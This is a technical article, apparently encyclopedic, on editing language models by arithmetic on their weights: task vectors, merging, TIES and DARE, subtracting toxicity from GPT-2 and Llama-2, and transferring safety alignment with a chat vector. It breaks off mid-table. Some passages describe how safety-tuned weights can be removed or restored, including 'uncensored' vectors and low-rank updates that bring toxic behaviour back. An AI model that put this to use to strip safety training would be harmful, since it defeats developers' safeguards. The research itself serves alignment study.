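# Adding, subtracting and restoring alignment traits through arithmetic on model weights

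## What a task vector is and how weights are added and subtracted

Task arithmetic changes a neural network's behaviour without further training, by adding numbers to its weights or subtracting numbers from them. The numbers come from comparing the model's weights before and after training on some task. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and tested it on image classifiers and language models. In one experiment, it reduced the share of toxic text generated by the language model GPT-2 Large. Other researchers have since applied it to safety-related traits, such as refusing harmful requests.

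### Weights, training and alignment

A language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed sequence of calculations, and weights, which are the numbers used in those calculations. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. Most weights are in large matrices, and each matrix multiplies the signals that pass through one part of the network. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and generates text one token at a time.

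In pre-training, developers start with random weights and adjust them in many small steps so that the model gives a higher probability to the actual next token in a large body of general text. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, including abusive text.

Fine-tuning continues training from there on a smaller dataset, such as solved maths problems or summaries of articles. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but most change very little. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models are Super Mario* that the changes are usually within 0.002.

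Safety alignment is further training meant to make a model decline harmful requests and avoid abusive or dangerous output while still helping with ordinary questions. Developers train the model on example answers or on people's judgements of which answers are better. This training changes the same weights as training on maths or code, so researchers began to ask whether arithmetic could add or remove its effects too.

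### The task vector and the edit

Let θ_pre stand for all the weights of the pre-trained model, written as one long list, and θ_ft for the weights after fine-tuning. The task vector τ is the difference, entry by entry:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

A "task" here means a dataset together with a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. The edit adds a multiple of τ to the weights θ of some model:

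θ_new = θ + λτ

The number λ is the scaling coefficient. The vector can be applied to θ_pre itself or to another model of the same architecture, such as one that someone else fine-tuned from θ_pre for a different purpose. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) uses the same term for an unrelated quantity, a vector in the activations (the temporary signals inside a running model) that the model computes from examples in its prompt, without changing any weights.

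A model with three weights is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a developer fine-tunes it on a collection of insults, and its weights change as shown in the table's second row.

| | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model, θ_pre | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned model, θ_ft | 0.56 | −0.24 | 0.81 |
| Task vector, τ | +0.06 | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| Addition, λ = 1 | 0.56 | −0.24 | 0.81 |
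| Half-strength edit, λ = 0.5 | 0.53 | −0.22 | 0.805 |
| Negation, λ = −1 | 0.44 | −0.16 | 0.79 |

Adding the task vector at λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model exactly. Adding it at half strength gives weights midway between those of the original and fine-tuned models. Negation means subtracting the task vector to weaken the behaviour that fine-tuning taught. Training raised w₁ from 0.50 to 0.56, so negation lowers it from 0.50 to 0.44.

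So negation moves the weights past the starting model, θ_pre, to a point that no training run visited. Training may not have visited the half-strength point either, since its path need not be straight, but that point lies between two working models, and the negated point does not. The fine-tuning run gave evidence about which weight changes make insults more likely. It is a further assumption that the opposite changes make insults less likely and leave everything else alone, and only testing the edited model can settle whether they do.

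### Choosing the scaling coefficient

Ilharco and colleagues choose λ by testing the edited model on held-out data (examples not used in fine-tuning) at values from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.05 or 0.1. To remove something by negation, they first flip the sign of τ, so λ stays positive. They then take the largest λ that keeps the loss of other abilities within a set limit. An image classifier must keep at least 95% of its original accuracy on a control task, the general image benchmark ImageNet. A language model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, must stay within 0.5 points of the original.

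In their image experiments, they fine-tuned CLIP models, which match images with text labels, on eight tasks such as recognising traffic signs, then subtracted each task's vector in turn. For the largest model, average accuracy on the unwanted tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. The small loss on ImageNet is partly due to the selection rule, which rejects any stronger edit, so on its own it is weak evidence that the edit is precise. A comparison with a random vector of the same size in every layer is stronger evidence. The random vector also left ImageNet accuracy at 72.9% but lowered accuracy on the unwanted tasks only to 60.9%, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

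Negation worked best where fine-tuning had raised accuracy most. Ilharco and colleagues describe this as a limitation, because a model that already shows a behaviour strongly improves little when trained on it, and the resulting vector points less clearly towards that behaviour.

For sums of several task vectors, a single λ between 0.3 and 0.5 came close to the best result in many of their experiments, though the best value varied widely. Trying another λ takes one evaluation and no training. A separate coefficient for each vector can do a little better. In one set of experiments with three vectors, it added 0.7 percentage points on average but needed 1,000 evaluations instead of 10.

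### What the models must share

The arithmetic works weight by weight, so the two models need the same architecture for each weight to have a counterpart. In nearly all experiments they also share their starting weights. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey by Song and Zheng (2026), calls this perhaps the most critical prerequisite.

A network's internal units have no natural order. Suppose one unit in a layer responds to questions and its neighbour responds to computer code. If the two units swap places, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, the network computes the same outputs. A layer of ten units has over 3.6 million such orderings. Two developers who each train a network from random weights will almost certainly end up with different orderings, so adding entries from one network to the other combines unrelated numbers. Fine-tuning from a common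 model avoids this, because pre-training has already given each unit its role and fine-tuning mostly preserves those roles. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also matters. When Ilharco and colleagues raised it during fine-tuning, models built from the sum of two vectors lost accuracy faster than the separate fine-tuned models did.

Researchers have looked for ways to avoid the need for a shared starting model. In the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) reorders the units of separately trained networks so that they correspond, then averages the networks. *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025) describes a transformation, similar to a rotation, that transfers a task vector between vision models with different pre-training. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) also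 describes a way to transfer vectors between models of the same architecture, and *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) extends transfer to models whose layers differ in width. These methods all transform the vector or the model first, and plain addition and subtraction still require a common starting model.

### LoRA

Full fine-tuning produces a task vector as large as the model itself. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, produces a far smaller one. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and train only an addition to it, which they write as the product of two thin matrices:

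W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is small, often below ten. GPT-3 has square weight matrices with 12,288 rows. Full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers in a matrix of that size, while B and A at rank 4 contain 98,304 in total. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the pre-trained model.

The task vector for that matrix is the product BA multiplied by a fixed scaling constant from the LoRA settings. Hu and colleagues point out that one can add it to W₀ for use, subtract it to recover the original weights, and then add a different one. By using rank 4 and adding to only two kinds of attention matrix, they shrank the file for a fine-tuned GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Matrices that LoRA leaves unchanged have a task vector of zero.

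The correct way to combine two LoRA models is to add their products, B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. An easy mistake is to add the thin matrices before multiplying, which gives (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂). This contains the extra terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which neither training run produced.

### Merging and linear interpolation

Model merging means combining the weights of two or more models into one model of the same size. It differs from an ensemble, which runs all the models and pools their answers, because a merged model costs no more to run than any one of its parents. The simplest form is linear interpolation between two sets of weights:

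θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, with α between 0 and 1

Interpolating between a pre-trained model and its fine-tuned version is the same as adding the task vector with λ = α, so the half-strength row of the table is the case α = 0.5. Between two models fine-tuned from the same start, α = 0.5 gives their average, which equals θ_pre + 0.5(τ₁ + τ₂). Interpolation therefore only produces models on the line segment between existing ones, whereas task arithmetic also allows negative coefficients and full-strength sums. To check whether the models in between still work, researchers measure the loss barrier, which is the highest loss along the segment minus the loss of the worse endpoint. Song and Zheng report that this barrier is much lower for models with a common pre-trained start than for independently trained ones.

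Adding vectors has a cost that grows with their number. In the CLIP experiments, a model with two added task vectors kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two separate fine-tuned models. With all eight vectors, the best model kept 91.2%, against 99.4% for a single model that the researchers trained on all eight tasks together. Interference is the part of a merged model's behaviour that the separate effects of its task vectors do not predict, and two clean-up steps, TIES and DARE, try to reduce it. (Why addition works as well as it does is a mathematical question with several proposed answers.)

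### TIES and DARE

In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) trace interference between task vectors to two causes. Many entries of a task vector do almost nothing for its own task but still dilute the useful entries of another vector, and sometimes two vectors change the same weight in opposite directions. Across eleven fine-tuned models, they could keep only the largest 20% of the changes and reset the rest to zero with no real loss of performance. Even after this trimming, sign conflicts occurred between just two models, and they became more common as more models were added.

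TIES works on each weight in three steps:

1. Trim: keep the largest changes in each task vector, typically the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. Settle the sign: add up the positive changes and the negative changes to the weight across all models, and keep the sign with the larger total.
3. Merge: average only the changes that have this sign, ignoring zeros.

The result is multiplied by λ and added to the starting weights. Suppose we merge the vector from the table with a second vector, (−0.03, +0.01, +0.05), and trimming keeps the two largest entries of each by magnitude. That leaves (+0.06, −0.04, 0) and (−0.03, 0, +0.05). The entries for w₁ have opposite signs, so the merge keeps the positive one because 0.06 is larger than 0.03. The merged vector is (+0.06, −0.04, +0.05). A plain average of the two original vectors would have given (+0.015, −0.015, +0.03), making every change much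 smaller.

With λ tuned on held-out data, T5-large models merged using TIES scored 76.9 on average, compared with 73.3 for plain task arithmetic. The separate fine-tuned models scored 88.8, so most of the loss from merging remained. But with fixed settings and without tuning, TIES did worse than plain addition on the smaller T5-base, scoring 69.7 compared with 73.2.

DARE ("drop and rescale"), introduced by Yu and colleagues, sets each entry in a task vector to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p). At p = 0.5, a draw that removes the change to w₂ turns (+0.06, −0.04, +0.01) into (+0.12, 0, +0.02). Each entry is zero half the time and doubled the other half, so its average over many draws equals the original. The same holds for the output of any single matrix multiplication, because dropping entries multiplies the expected contribution of the fine-tuning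 by 1 − p and rescaling restores it. This argument doesn't limit how far a single draw may stray from the average, so the safe value of p has to be found by experiment.

The weight changes turned out to be highly redundant. Yu and colleagues removed 90% of them, and 99% in the largest models, with little effect on tests of maths, coding and instruction-following. Without rescaling, dropping even 30% or 40% noticeably hurt performance. DARE also depends on the changes being small, and it stopped working when continued pre-training on more text produced changes that reached about 0.03. None of these tests measured refusals or toxicity, so they show redundancy only for skills, and it may not carry over to alignment.

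### Measuring harm and retained ability

Every edit needs two measurements, one of the behaviour it targets and one of everything else the model does, because damage to the model's general abilities can also suppress the unwanted behaviour. In the CLIP experiments, training directly against the unwanted tasks cut accuracy on them to about 4%, lower than any subtraction achieved, but ImageNet accuracy also fell from 75.5% to 16.3%.

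To measure toxicity, researchers have the model write many passages and then score them with an automatic classifier. Ilharco and colleagues scored 1,000 passages with the open-source program Detoxify. They also used the Perspective API, an online scoring service, to score 25 continuations of each prompt in a standard set. They began the 1,000 passages with a phrase meant to provoke toxic text, so the percentages depend on that prompt and do not measure how often the model produces toxic text in everyday use.

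Researchers usually test refusal by giving the model a fixed list of harmful requests and counting how often it complies. They identify compliance with keyword matching, a classifier or another language model. Careful studies also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

Retained ability is harder to measure. Ilharco and colleagues used perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity detects broken language quickly, but a model can write fluent English and still have lost the ability to do arithmetic. Yu and colleagues tested more practical skills, using GSM8K and MATH for mathematical problems, HumanEval and MBPP for short programs, and AlpacaEval for following instructions.

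## Experiments that subtract toxic behaviour

Ilharco and colleagues used negation to make GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019, less toxic. Pre-training had left these models with some tendency to write abuse. The researchers trained a copy of the model on toxic text and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original, rather than training the model further on cleaner text, as is usual.

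### The GPT-2 experiment

The training text came from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity scores between 0 and 1. The researchers kept the comments that scored above 0.8 and fine-tuned GPT-2 on them for five passes through the data. The resulting model, which they used only to obtain the task vector, wrote toxic passages more than half the time.

The experiment compared subtraction with three other ways of changing GPT-2 Large. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on comments from the Civil Comments dataset with toxicity scores below 0.2. The second was gradient ascent, which trains on the toxic comments but adjusts the weights to make those comments less likely. The third was adding a random vector of the same size as the task vector. For each version of the model, 1,000 generated passages were scored with Detoxify, and perplexity was measured on Wikipedia text.

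| GPT-2 Large | Toxic passages | Average toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 0.56 | 16.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| Random vector added | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.45 | above 10¹⁰ |

Subtraction cut the number of toxic passages from 48 to 8 in 1,000. The random vector left it at 48, so disturbing the weights by that amount doesn't by itself make the model less toxic. Perplexity rose from 16.4 to 16.9, the most that the rule for choosing the scaling coefficient allowed, so the researchers effectively set the size of this increase in advance.

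After gradient ascent, the model wrote nothing that Detoxify counted as toxic, but its perplexity was above ten billion, so it could no longer predict English text. A toxicity classifier's scores mean little when the text is no longer language. Detoxify still gave the model's passages an average score of 0.45, close to that of the deliberately toxic model, while the average for the two smaller GPT-2 models after gradient ascent was 0.00.

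The comparison is also unfair to gradient ascent, which the table includes only at full strength. In their image experiments, Ilharco and colleagues tried moving only part of the way from the original model to the one trained by gradient ascent, and this removed the unwanted ability with less damage than subtraction did. They recommend this partial move for models that already show the unwanted behaviour strongly, where subtraction works less well, but they don't report testing it on text.

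Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments is the more practical alternative to subtraction. It left 18 toxic passages in 1,000, against 8 for subtraction, a difference of borderline statistical significance for samples of this size. Fine-tuning also raised perplexity more, but the researchers had tuned the strength of the subtraction to limit perplexity and made no such adjustment to the fine-tuned model. The results support the claim that subtraction can match ordinary fine-tuning here, but only weakly support the claim that it is better.

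The effect was smaller in smaller models. On GPT-2 Medium, subtraction reduced toxic passages from 4.3% to 1.8%. On GPT-2 Small, it reduced them from 3.7% to 2.5%, but the random vector alone reduced them to 3.2%. That difference of seven passages in 1,000 is only weak evidence that the real vector worked better than the random one.

A second test used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings from the web that researchers use to provoke toxic continuations. Ilharco and colleagues used the Perspective API to score the most toxic continuation of each prompt. Subtraction again lowered toxicity for GPT-2 Large with little change in perplexity, so the main result doesn't depend on a single classifier. But much toxicity remained on the 1,200 hardest prompts.

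GPT-2 models are small and had no safety training, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about chat models, which developers have already trained to refuse harmful requests. The only check for side effects was perplexity on encyclopedia text, a measure that can miss a loss of skill.

The experiment also lacks a control for writing style. The comments in Civil Comments are short, informal and argumentative, so fine-tuning on them teaches that style along with toxicity, and subtraction removes some of both. The random vector can't separate these effects because it contains neither. A better control would be to subtract the vector produced by fine-tuning on the dataset's polite comments. If that also reduced toxicity, part of the original result would come from the change in style.

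### Separating toxicity from what other vectors share

Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) address this kind of overlap in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*. A toxic vector contains changes that many other kinds of fine-tuning would also make, so subtracting all of it can damage unrelated abilities. They compare the toxic vector with a pool of others, split it into a shared part and a unique part, and subtract only the unique part.

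The split works on one weight matrix at a time. A matrix turns an input signal into an output signal, and the outputs it can produce make up its column space. Let W₁ be the change to a matrix in the toxic vector and W₂ the change to the same matrix in another vector. Singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation, gives a matrix U₁ whose columns are perpendicular directions that span the column space of W₁. The matrix

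P₁ = U₁U₁ᵀ

is then a projection. It keeps the part of a signal that lies in the column space of W₁ and deletes the rest. P₂ does the same for W₂.

Applying both projections in turn shows what the two changes have in common. If W₁ can change outputs in the directions x and y, and W₂ in the directions x and z, then the product P₁P₂ leaves x unchanged and reduces y and z to zero. This means x is an eigenvector of the product with eigenvalue 1, while y and z have eigenvalue 0. So x belongs to the shared part, and y is unique to the toxic vector.

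Real task vectors never line up this neatly, so Damirchi and colleagues count a direction as shared if its eigenvalue exceeds 0.85. For two vectors, this means that the closest directions in the two column spaces lie within about 23 degrees of each other. If P_shared is the projection onto all such directions, the rest of the method is short:

W_shared = P_shared W₁

W_unique = W₁ − W_shared

W_new = W_pre − λW_unique

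Damirchi and colleagues describe the 0.85 threshold as the method's only setting, but applying the method to fully fine-tuned models also requires a rule for ignoring weak directions. Full fine-tuning usually changes a square weight matrix in every output direction, at least slightly. The projection for such a change deletes nothing, so a toxic vector compared with that change would appear entirely shared.

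### Results on Llama-2

For the toxicity experiment, Damirchi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 2023 model Llama-2-7B on toxic text from RealToxicityPrompts and, separately, on toxic text from ToxiGen, a set of about 250,000 machine-generated statements. They trained with DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size of the weights separately from their direction.

Negating a plain LoRA module is simple, because its task vector is the product BA up to a fixed constant. The negated model has the weights W₀ − λBA. Reversing the sign of either B or A achieves this, but reversing both has no effect, since (−B)(−A) = BA. With DoRA, the product isn't the whole change, so the task vector has to be computed as the difference between the full weight matrices before and after fine-tuning.

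The pool of other vectors came from public fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B. The main text gives the number as seven, but the appendix lists ten. They include models for physics problems, clinical notes, questions about the Roman Empire and text in 500 languages, as well as Meta's chat model. Damirchi and colleagues scored each edited model on the two toxicity tests, where lower is better, and on four control tests: GSM8K for mathematics, BBH for reasoning, MMLU for general knowledge and TydiQA for questions in several languages.

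| Llama-2-7B | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Average of control tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.7 | 34.4 | 22.9 |
| Whole task vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.17 | 34.9 |
| Unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.90 | 34.2 or 34.7 |

In the third row, plain subtraction cut toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts by two thirds but hardly changed it on ToxiGen. It also lowered the BBH score from 39.0 to 30.1 and the MMLU score from 41.7 to 37.8, a decline that the GPT-2 experiment could not have detected.

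Subtracting only the unique part did much better on both toxicity tests and lost little on the controls. (The last row has two control averages because there were two toxic vectors.) The 47% reduction that the paper reports on ToxiGen is a drop of 47 percentage points, or 59% of the original score.

Model Surgery, the closest competitor, trains a simple classifier on the model's activations to recognise toxicity, then uses it to find and change the relevant rows of the weight matrices. It did slightly better than the decomposition on RealToxicityPrompts and on the control average, so the decomposition was better only on ToxiGen. Three other methods (contrastive decoding, safe activation and feature subtraction) left the ToxiGen score above 53.

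Damirchi and colleagues took the baseline results from the paper that introduced Model Surgery, so the whole vector and the unique part may come from different fine-tuning runs. If they do, the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the decomposition alone. Their tests with different pools provide better evidence. Subtraction hurt performance on the control tests most when the pool held only the two chat models, and the damage grew more slowly as they added more vectors, as one would expect if the comparison identifies general abilities.

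The choice of models in the pool also matters. Damirchi and colleagues describe the other models as unrelated to toxic text, but Meta trained one of them, its chat model, to avoid such text. If that training changed the same directions as the toxic fine-tuning, the method would treat those directions as shared and not subtract them. The result also depends on the threshold. At 0.8, more toxicity remained because the method treated parts of the toxic change as shared. When the threshold was too high, it treated shared directions as unique, and control scores fell sharply as the subtraction grew stronger.

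### Choosing which layers to subtract from

Chat models raise a related problem, since the vector that makes one harmful usually comes from a model that also follows instructions, and subtracting it can weaken that ability too. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic*, try to protect instruction-following by leaving most layers out of the subtraction. They remove willingness to answer harmful requests, which is different from toxic language because a model can politely explain how to commit a crime.

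They begin with three versions of Llama-3-8B, a Meta model from 2024: the pre-trained base model, Meta's instruction-following version, and an "uncensored" version that an outside developer fine-tuned to refuse less often. From these they compute three differences:

instruction vector = θ_instruct − θ_base

complex vector = θ_uncensored − θ_base

task vector = θ_uncensored − θ_instruct

For each layer, they measure the cosine similarity between the instruction vector and the complex vector. It equals 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Chen and colleagues interpret high similarity as a sign that the layer mainly serves instruction following. They set the task vector to zero in every layer where the similarity is 0.95 or more and subtract what remains. Only about 10% of the layer vectors survived this cut. (For adding skills, they use a gentler version that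 ranks the layers by similarity and gives each a weight between 0 and 1.)

The similarity rule may mostly select the layers that the uncensored training changed most, much as TIES keeps the largest entries of a task vector. The complex vector is the sum of the instruction vector and the task vector, so if the uncensored training barely changed a layer, the sum is almost identical to the instruction vector and the similarity is close to 1, whatever the layer does. When the instruction and task vectors are perpendicular, the similarity drops below 0.95 only if the uncensored training changed the layer at least about a third as much as instruction training did.

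Chen and colleagues subtracted the reduced vector from five chat models that other developers had built on Llama-3-8B for Traditional Chinese, German, Japanese, Russian and Thai. They translated 330 harmful questions, covering 11 categories, into each language and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). The German model's score fell from 3.60 to 2.57. They also claim that scores fell below 2 in all the languages, which the German score contradicts. They report lower harm scores than with plain subtraction, DARE or a method called Safety Arithmetic, and results on ordinary language tests close to those of the unedited models.

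This suggests that a vector made from an English-centred model can change behaviour in other languages, provided the models share a base. About a tenth of the layer vectors was enough to make models less willing to answer harmful questions, which adds to DARE's evidence of redundancy in weight changes for skills such as maths and coding. The comparison with plain subtraction is less clear, because Chen and colleagues used a scaling coefficient of 1.0 for their own method and 0.8 for plain subtraction.

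These experiments give only indirect evidence that subtraction doesn't harm instruction following. The language tests covered reading comprehension, logical inference and factual questions. They didn't measure how well the models followed instructions or whether the models had begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Subtracting the uncensored vector is the same as adding θ_instruct − θ_uncensored. That difference is a safety vector, meaning the weights of a safety-aligned model minus those of a less safe counterpart. Such an experiment can therefore be described as either removing harm or adding safety.

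### Removing toxic directions without fine-tuning

All of these methods need a model trained to behave badly. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* with ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), which finds directions linked to toxicity in a model's activations and removes them from its weights.

ProFS needs pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences. Uppaal and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia and toxic counterparts generated by a language model. They ran each sentence through the model and recorded an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the sentence at a given layer. Subtracting the non-toxic embeddings from the toxic ones gives a matrix T₀ with one row per pair. If the two sentences share a context, most of what they have in common cancels out.

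The method then takes three steps at each layer it edits:

1. Find μ, the average embedding of the non-toxic sentences, and remove this direction from T₀ to get T.
2. Apply singular value decomposition to T and keep the k strongest directions, v₁ to v_k. The projection onto them is P_toxic = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_kv_kᵀ.
3. Replace the weight matrix W with (I − P_toxic)W, where I is the identity matrix.

The last step is the same as W − P_toxic W, so ProFS is also a subtraction, but it uses the model's own weights to compute the vector it subtracts. It edits only the output matrices of the feed-forward blocks, matrices that earlier research had linked to stored concepts, and it leaves the lower layers unchanged.

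To check what the directions represent, Uppaal and colleagues looked for the words in GPT-2's vocabulary that matched each one best. The first two directions matched swear words and insults. The third and fourth matched ordinary topics, such as disclaimers and nations, and μ matched punctuation and common words like "the". To choose k, they started from a statistical estimate and refined it by cross-validation, which compares candidate values on held-out data. They settled on k = 2 for GPT-2 and k = 10 for four larger models, and they acknowledge that a poor choice of directions can badly damage a model. (Whether safety as a whole has a small set of directions of its own, a safety subspace, is a separate and disputed question.)

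Removing μ first proved essential. With this step, ProFS reduced GPT-2 Medium's toxicity score from 48.0% to 26.8%, while perplexity rose from 29.7 to 32.5. Without it, toxicity fell further, to 9.9%, but as with gradient ascent, the model was broken. Its perplexity reached 94.9 and it wrote nonsense.

These percentages aren't comparable with those of Ilharco and colleagues, because Uppaal and colleagues used the prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that are most likely to provoke toxic text. Ilharco and colleagues found that only 4.3% of the passages generated by the same unedited model were toxic.

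### ProFS and preference training

Uppaal and colleagues compare ProFS with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alignment method that trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred text more likely relative to the other. DPO reduced GPT-2 Medium's toxicity score to about 36% with 2,000 pairs, while ProFS reduced it to 26.8% with 500 pairs. DPO kept the model more fluent, with a perplexity of 29.9. DExperts, which uses additional models to steer the choice of each word, lowered toxicity to 13.9%, but it slows the model down and makes its text less fluent.

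The side effects were small on larger models. ProFS lowered Mistral 7B's average accuracy on seven question-answering and reasoning tests from 64.2% to 63.6%, while DPO raised it to 65.3%. ProFS slightly raised accuracy for OPT 6.7B and GPT-J 6B. In a wider test, Uppaal and colleagues applied both methods to Mistral 7B using 500 examples of helpful and harmless answers. GPT-4o mini judged the ProFS model's answers better than the original's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for DPO.

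The mathematical link between the two methods concerns the first step of DPO training. For a simplified model with one weight matrix, Uppaal and colleagues show that this step changes the matrix in proportion to the average, over all pairs, of

w_p x_pᵀ − w_r x_rᵀ

Here x_p and x_r are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected texts, and w_p and w_r are the vectors for the words that follow them. Like ProFS, DPO therefore starts from differences between embeddings. DPO averages these differences, which cancels random variation only when there are many pairs. ProFS uses singular value decomposition, which extracts the strongest common directions from fewer pairs. They therefore call ProFS a denoised version of a single DPO step.

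They tested the link by measuring how much of the first DPO update lies within the toxic directions that ProFS finds. The share was well above that for a random matrix and grew as the number of pairs rose from 8 to 128. The agreement was strongest in the later layers. Neither the derivation nor this test covers the many steps that follow in a full DPO run.

ProFS also tolerates wrong labels. When Uppaal and colleagues swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels on half the pairs, its effect barely changed, while DPO got worse. Swapping a pair reverses the sign of one row of T, which leaves TᵀT unchanged, and the directions depend only on TᵀT. The labels therefore affect only the calculation of μ. The drawback is that ProFS removes whatever separates the two sides of the pairs most consistently, so the quality of the pairs matters more than the labels. If toxic sentences were also shorter or more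 informal, ProFS could remove some of that difference too.

### Whether the behaviour can return

Ilharco et al., Damirchi et al. and Chen et al. tested their edited models without further training, so their results don't show whether ordinary fine-tuning, for example on a company's customer emails, would bring the removed behaviour back. Someone who has the task vector can restore the behaviour by adding the vector back with the same coefficient.

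Uppaal and colleagues cite research which found that a model trained with DPO had learned to steer its activations around the regions linked to toxicity, which remained in place, and that this made the training easy to undo. ProFS deletes the toxic directions from the output of the matrices it edits, but a small update could reverse this too. The deleted part, P_toxic W, has rank k at most, so a LoRA module of rank 2 for each edited matrix in GPT-2, or rank 10 in the larger models, is big enough to restore the original weights exactly. Further training wouldn't necessarily make that change by accident. To test this, researchers would have to fine-tune the edited model on harmless text and on toxic text, and measure its toxicity again after each.

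## Experiments that add alignment or personality to another model

Safety training is expensive, but its result is only a set of changes to a model's weights. Several research groups have therefore copied those changes from one model to another. They add the aligned model's task vector to a relative, a model that descends from the same pre-trained model but never had the safety training. (Repairing a model that has lost its safety training and blending two finished models are related uses with experiments of their own.)

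### Chat Vector

Developers often adapt an English-centred model to another language by continuing its pre-training on text in that language. The model then writes the language better, but it hasn't learned to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, so developers usually fine-tune it on example answers and apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to give answers that people rate highly. RLHF is unstable, and it requires human judgements in the new language and enough memory to hold several models at once. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to replace RLHF with an addition to the model's weights.

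They worked with the 13-billion-weight version of Llama-2, which Meta released both as a base model and as a chat model trained with RLHF. The method has three steps:

1. Continue pre-training the base model on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text, which gives the weights θ_Chinese.
2. Compute the chat vector, θ_chat − θ_base.
3. Add it at full strength: θ_new = θ_Chinese + (θ_chat − θ_base).

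The new model therefore equals the base model plus two task vectors, one from Chinese text and one from Meta's chat training. Some versions also had ordinary fine-tuning on about 80,000 Chinese prompts and answers, most of them generated by GPT-4.

To measure instruction following, Huang and colleagues translated 80 varied questions into Chinese. GPT-4 scored the answers from 0 to 10, with its own answers counting as a 10. To measure safety, they used 200 Chinese prompts in each of seven categories, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer was unsafe.

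| Llama-2-13B, Traditional Chinese | Instruction score | Unsafe: insults | Unsafe: crime | Unsafe: average of seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese pre-training and fine-tuning | 6.13 | 66.0% | 37.5% | 21.4% |
| Chinese pre-training, plus chat vector | 7.03 | 13.5% | 8.0% | 6.1% |
| Chinese pre-training and fine-tuning, plus chat vector | 7.37 | 7.5% | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| Chat model, then Chinese pre-training and fine-tuning | 6.46 | 13.0% | 14.5% | 7.9% |

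Adding the chat vector to the fine-tuned model cut unsafe answers from 21.4% to 3.4% and also raised the instruction score. The drop in unsafe answers came from the insults, discrimination, crime and privacy categories. In the other three categories, which include physical harm, the fine-tuned model already gave few unsafe answers.

The model in the last row of the table shows that the order of training matters. It had the same kinds of training as the model above it, but started from Meta's chat model and learned Chinese afterwards. It followed instructions less well and gave more than twice as many unsafe answers, which suggests that the later training overwrote part of the alignment.

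A test with translated openings from RealToxicityPrompts gave a similar result. The average toxicity score was 0.16 after Chinese pre-training alone, 0.11 when that pre-training started from the chat model, and 0.07 when Huang and colleagues added the chat vector at the end.

The method also worked with other models. Chat vectors from two other developers' versions of Llama-2 gave instruction scores of 6.85 and 7.28. On a Korean version of Llama-2, adding the chat vector gave a score of 6.08, compared with 4.15 for fine-tuning. With a Chinese version of Mistral 7B, Huang and colleagues had to leave out the layers that convert words to numbers and back, because the two models' vocabularies differed in size. They added the rest of the chat vector at half strength, and the resulting model scored 7.77, compared with 7.34 for the developer's own instruction-following model.

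Evidence that the addition preserves knowledge is weaker. On a Chinese exam benchmark, a 7-billion-weight model scored 25.9% before the addition and 26.9% after it. The questions have four options, so both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the model showed little knowledge that the addition could have removed. The same model kept most of its English, scoring 7.04 on the English questions, while fine-tuning on Chinese examples reduced the score to 1.64.

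Huang and colleagues used no human judges for these scores. They also had no model trained with RLHF in Chinese for comparison, so they leave open whether the addition can fully replace that training.

### Answers in the wrong language

The chat vector sometimes made models answer Chinese questions in English. The problem was worst in Chinese-LLaMA, a model that other developers had adapted to Chinese. With the vector added, it answered only 20.9% of the safety prompts in Chinese. Halving the scaling coefficient λ solved the language problem, but in one case it also removed much of the benefit.

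| Chinese-LLaMA-13B | Safety answers in Chinese | Instruction score | Unsafe answers, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, λ = 1 | 20.9% | 7.07 | 0.7% |
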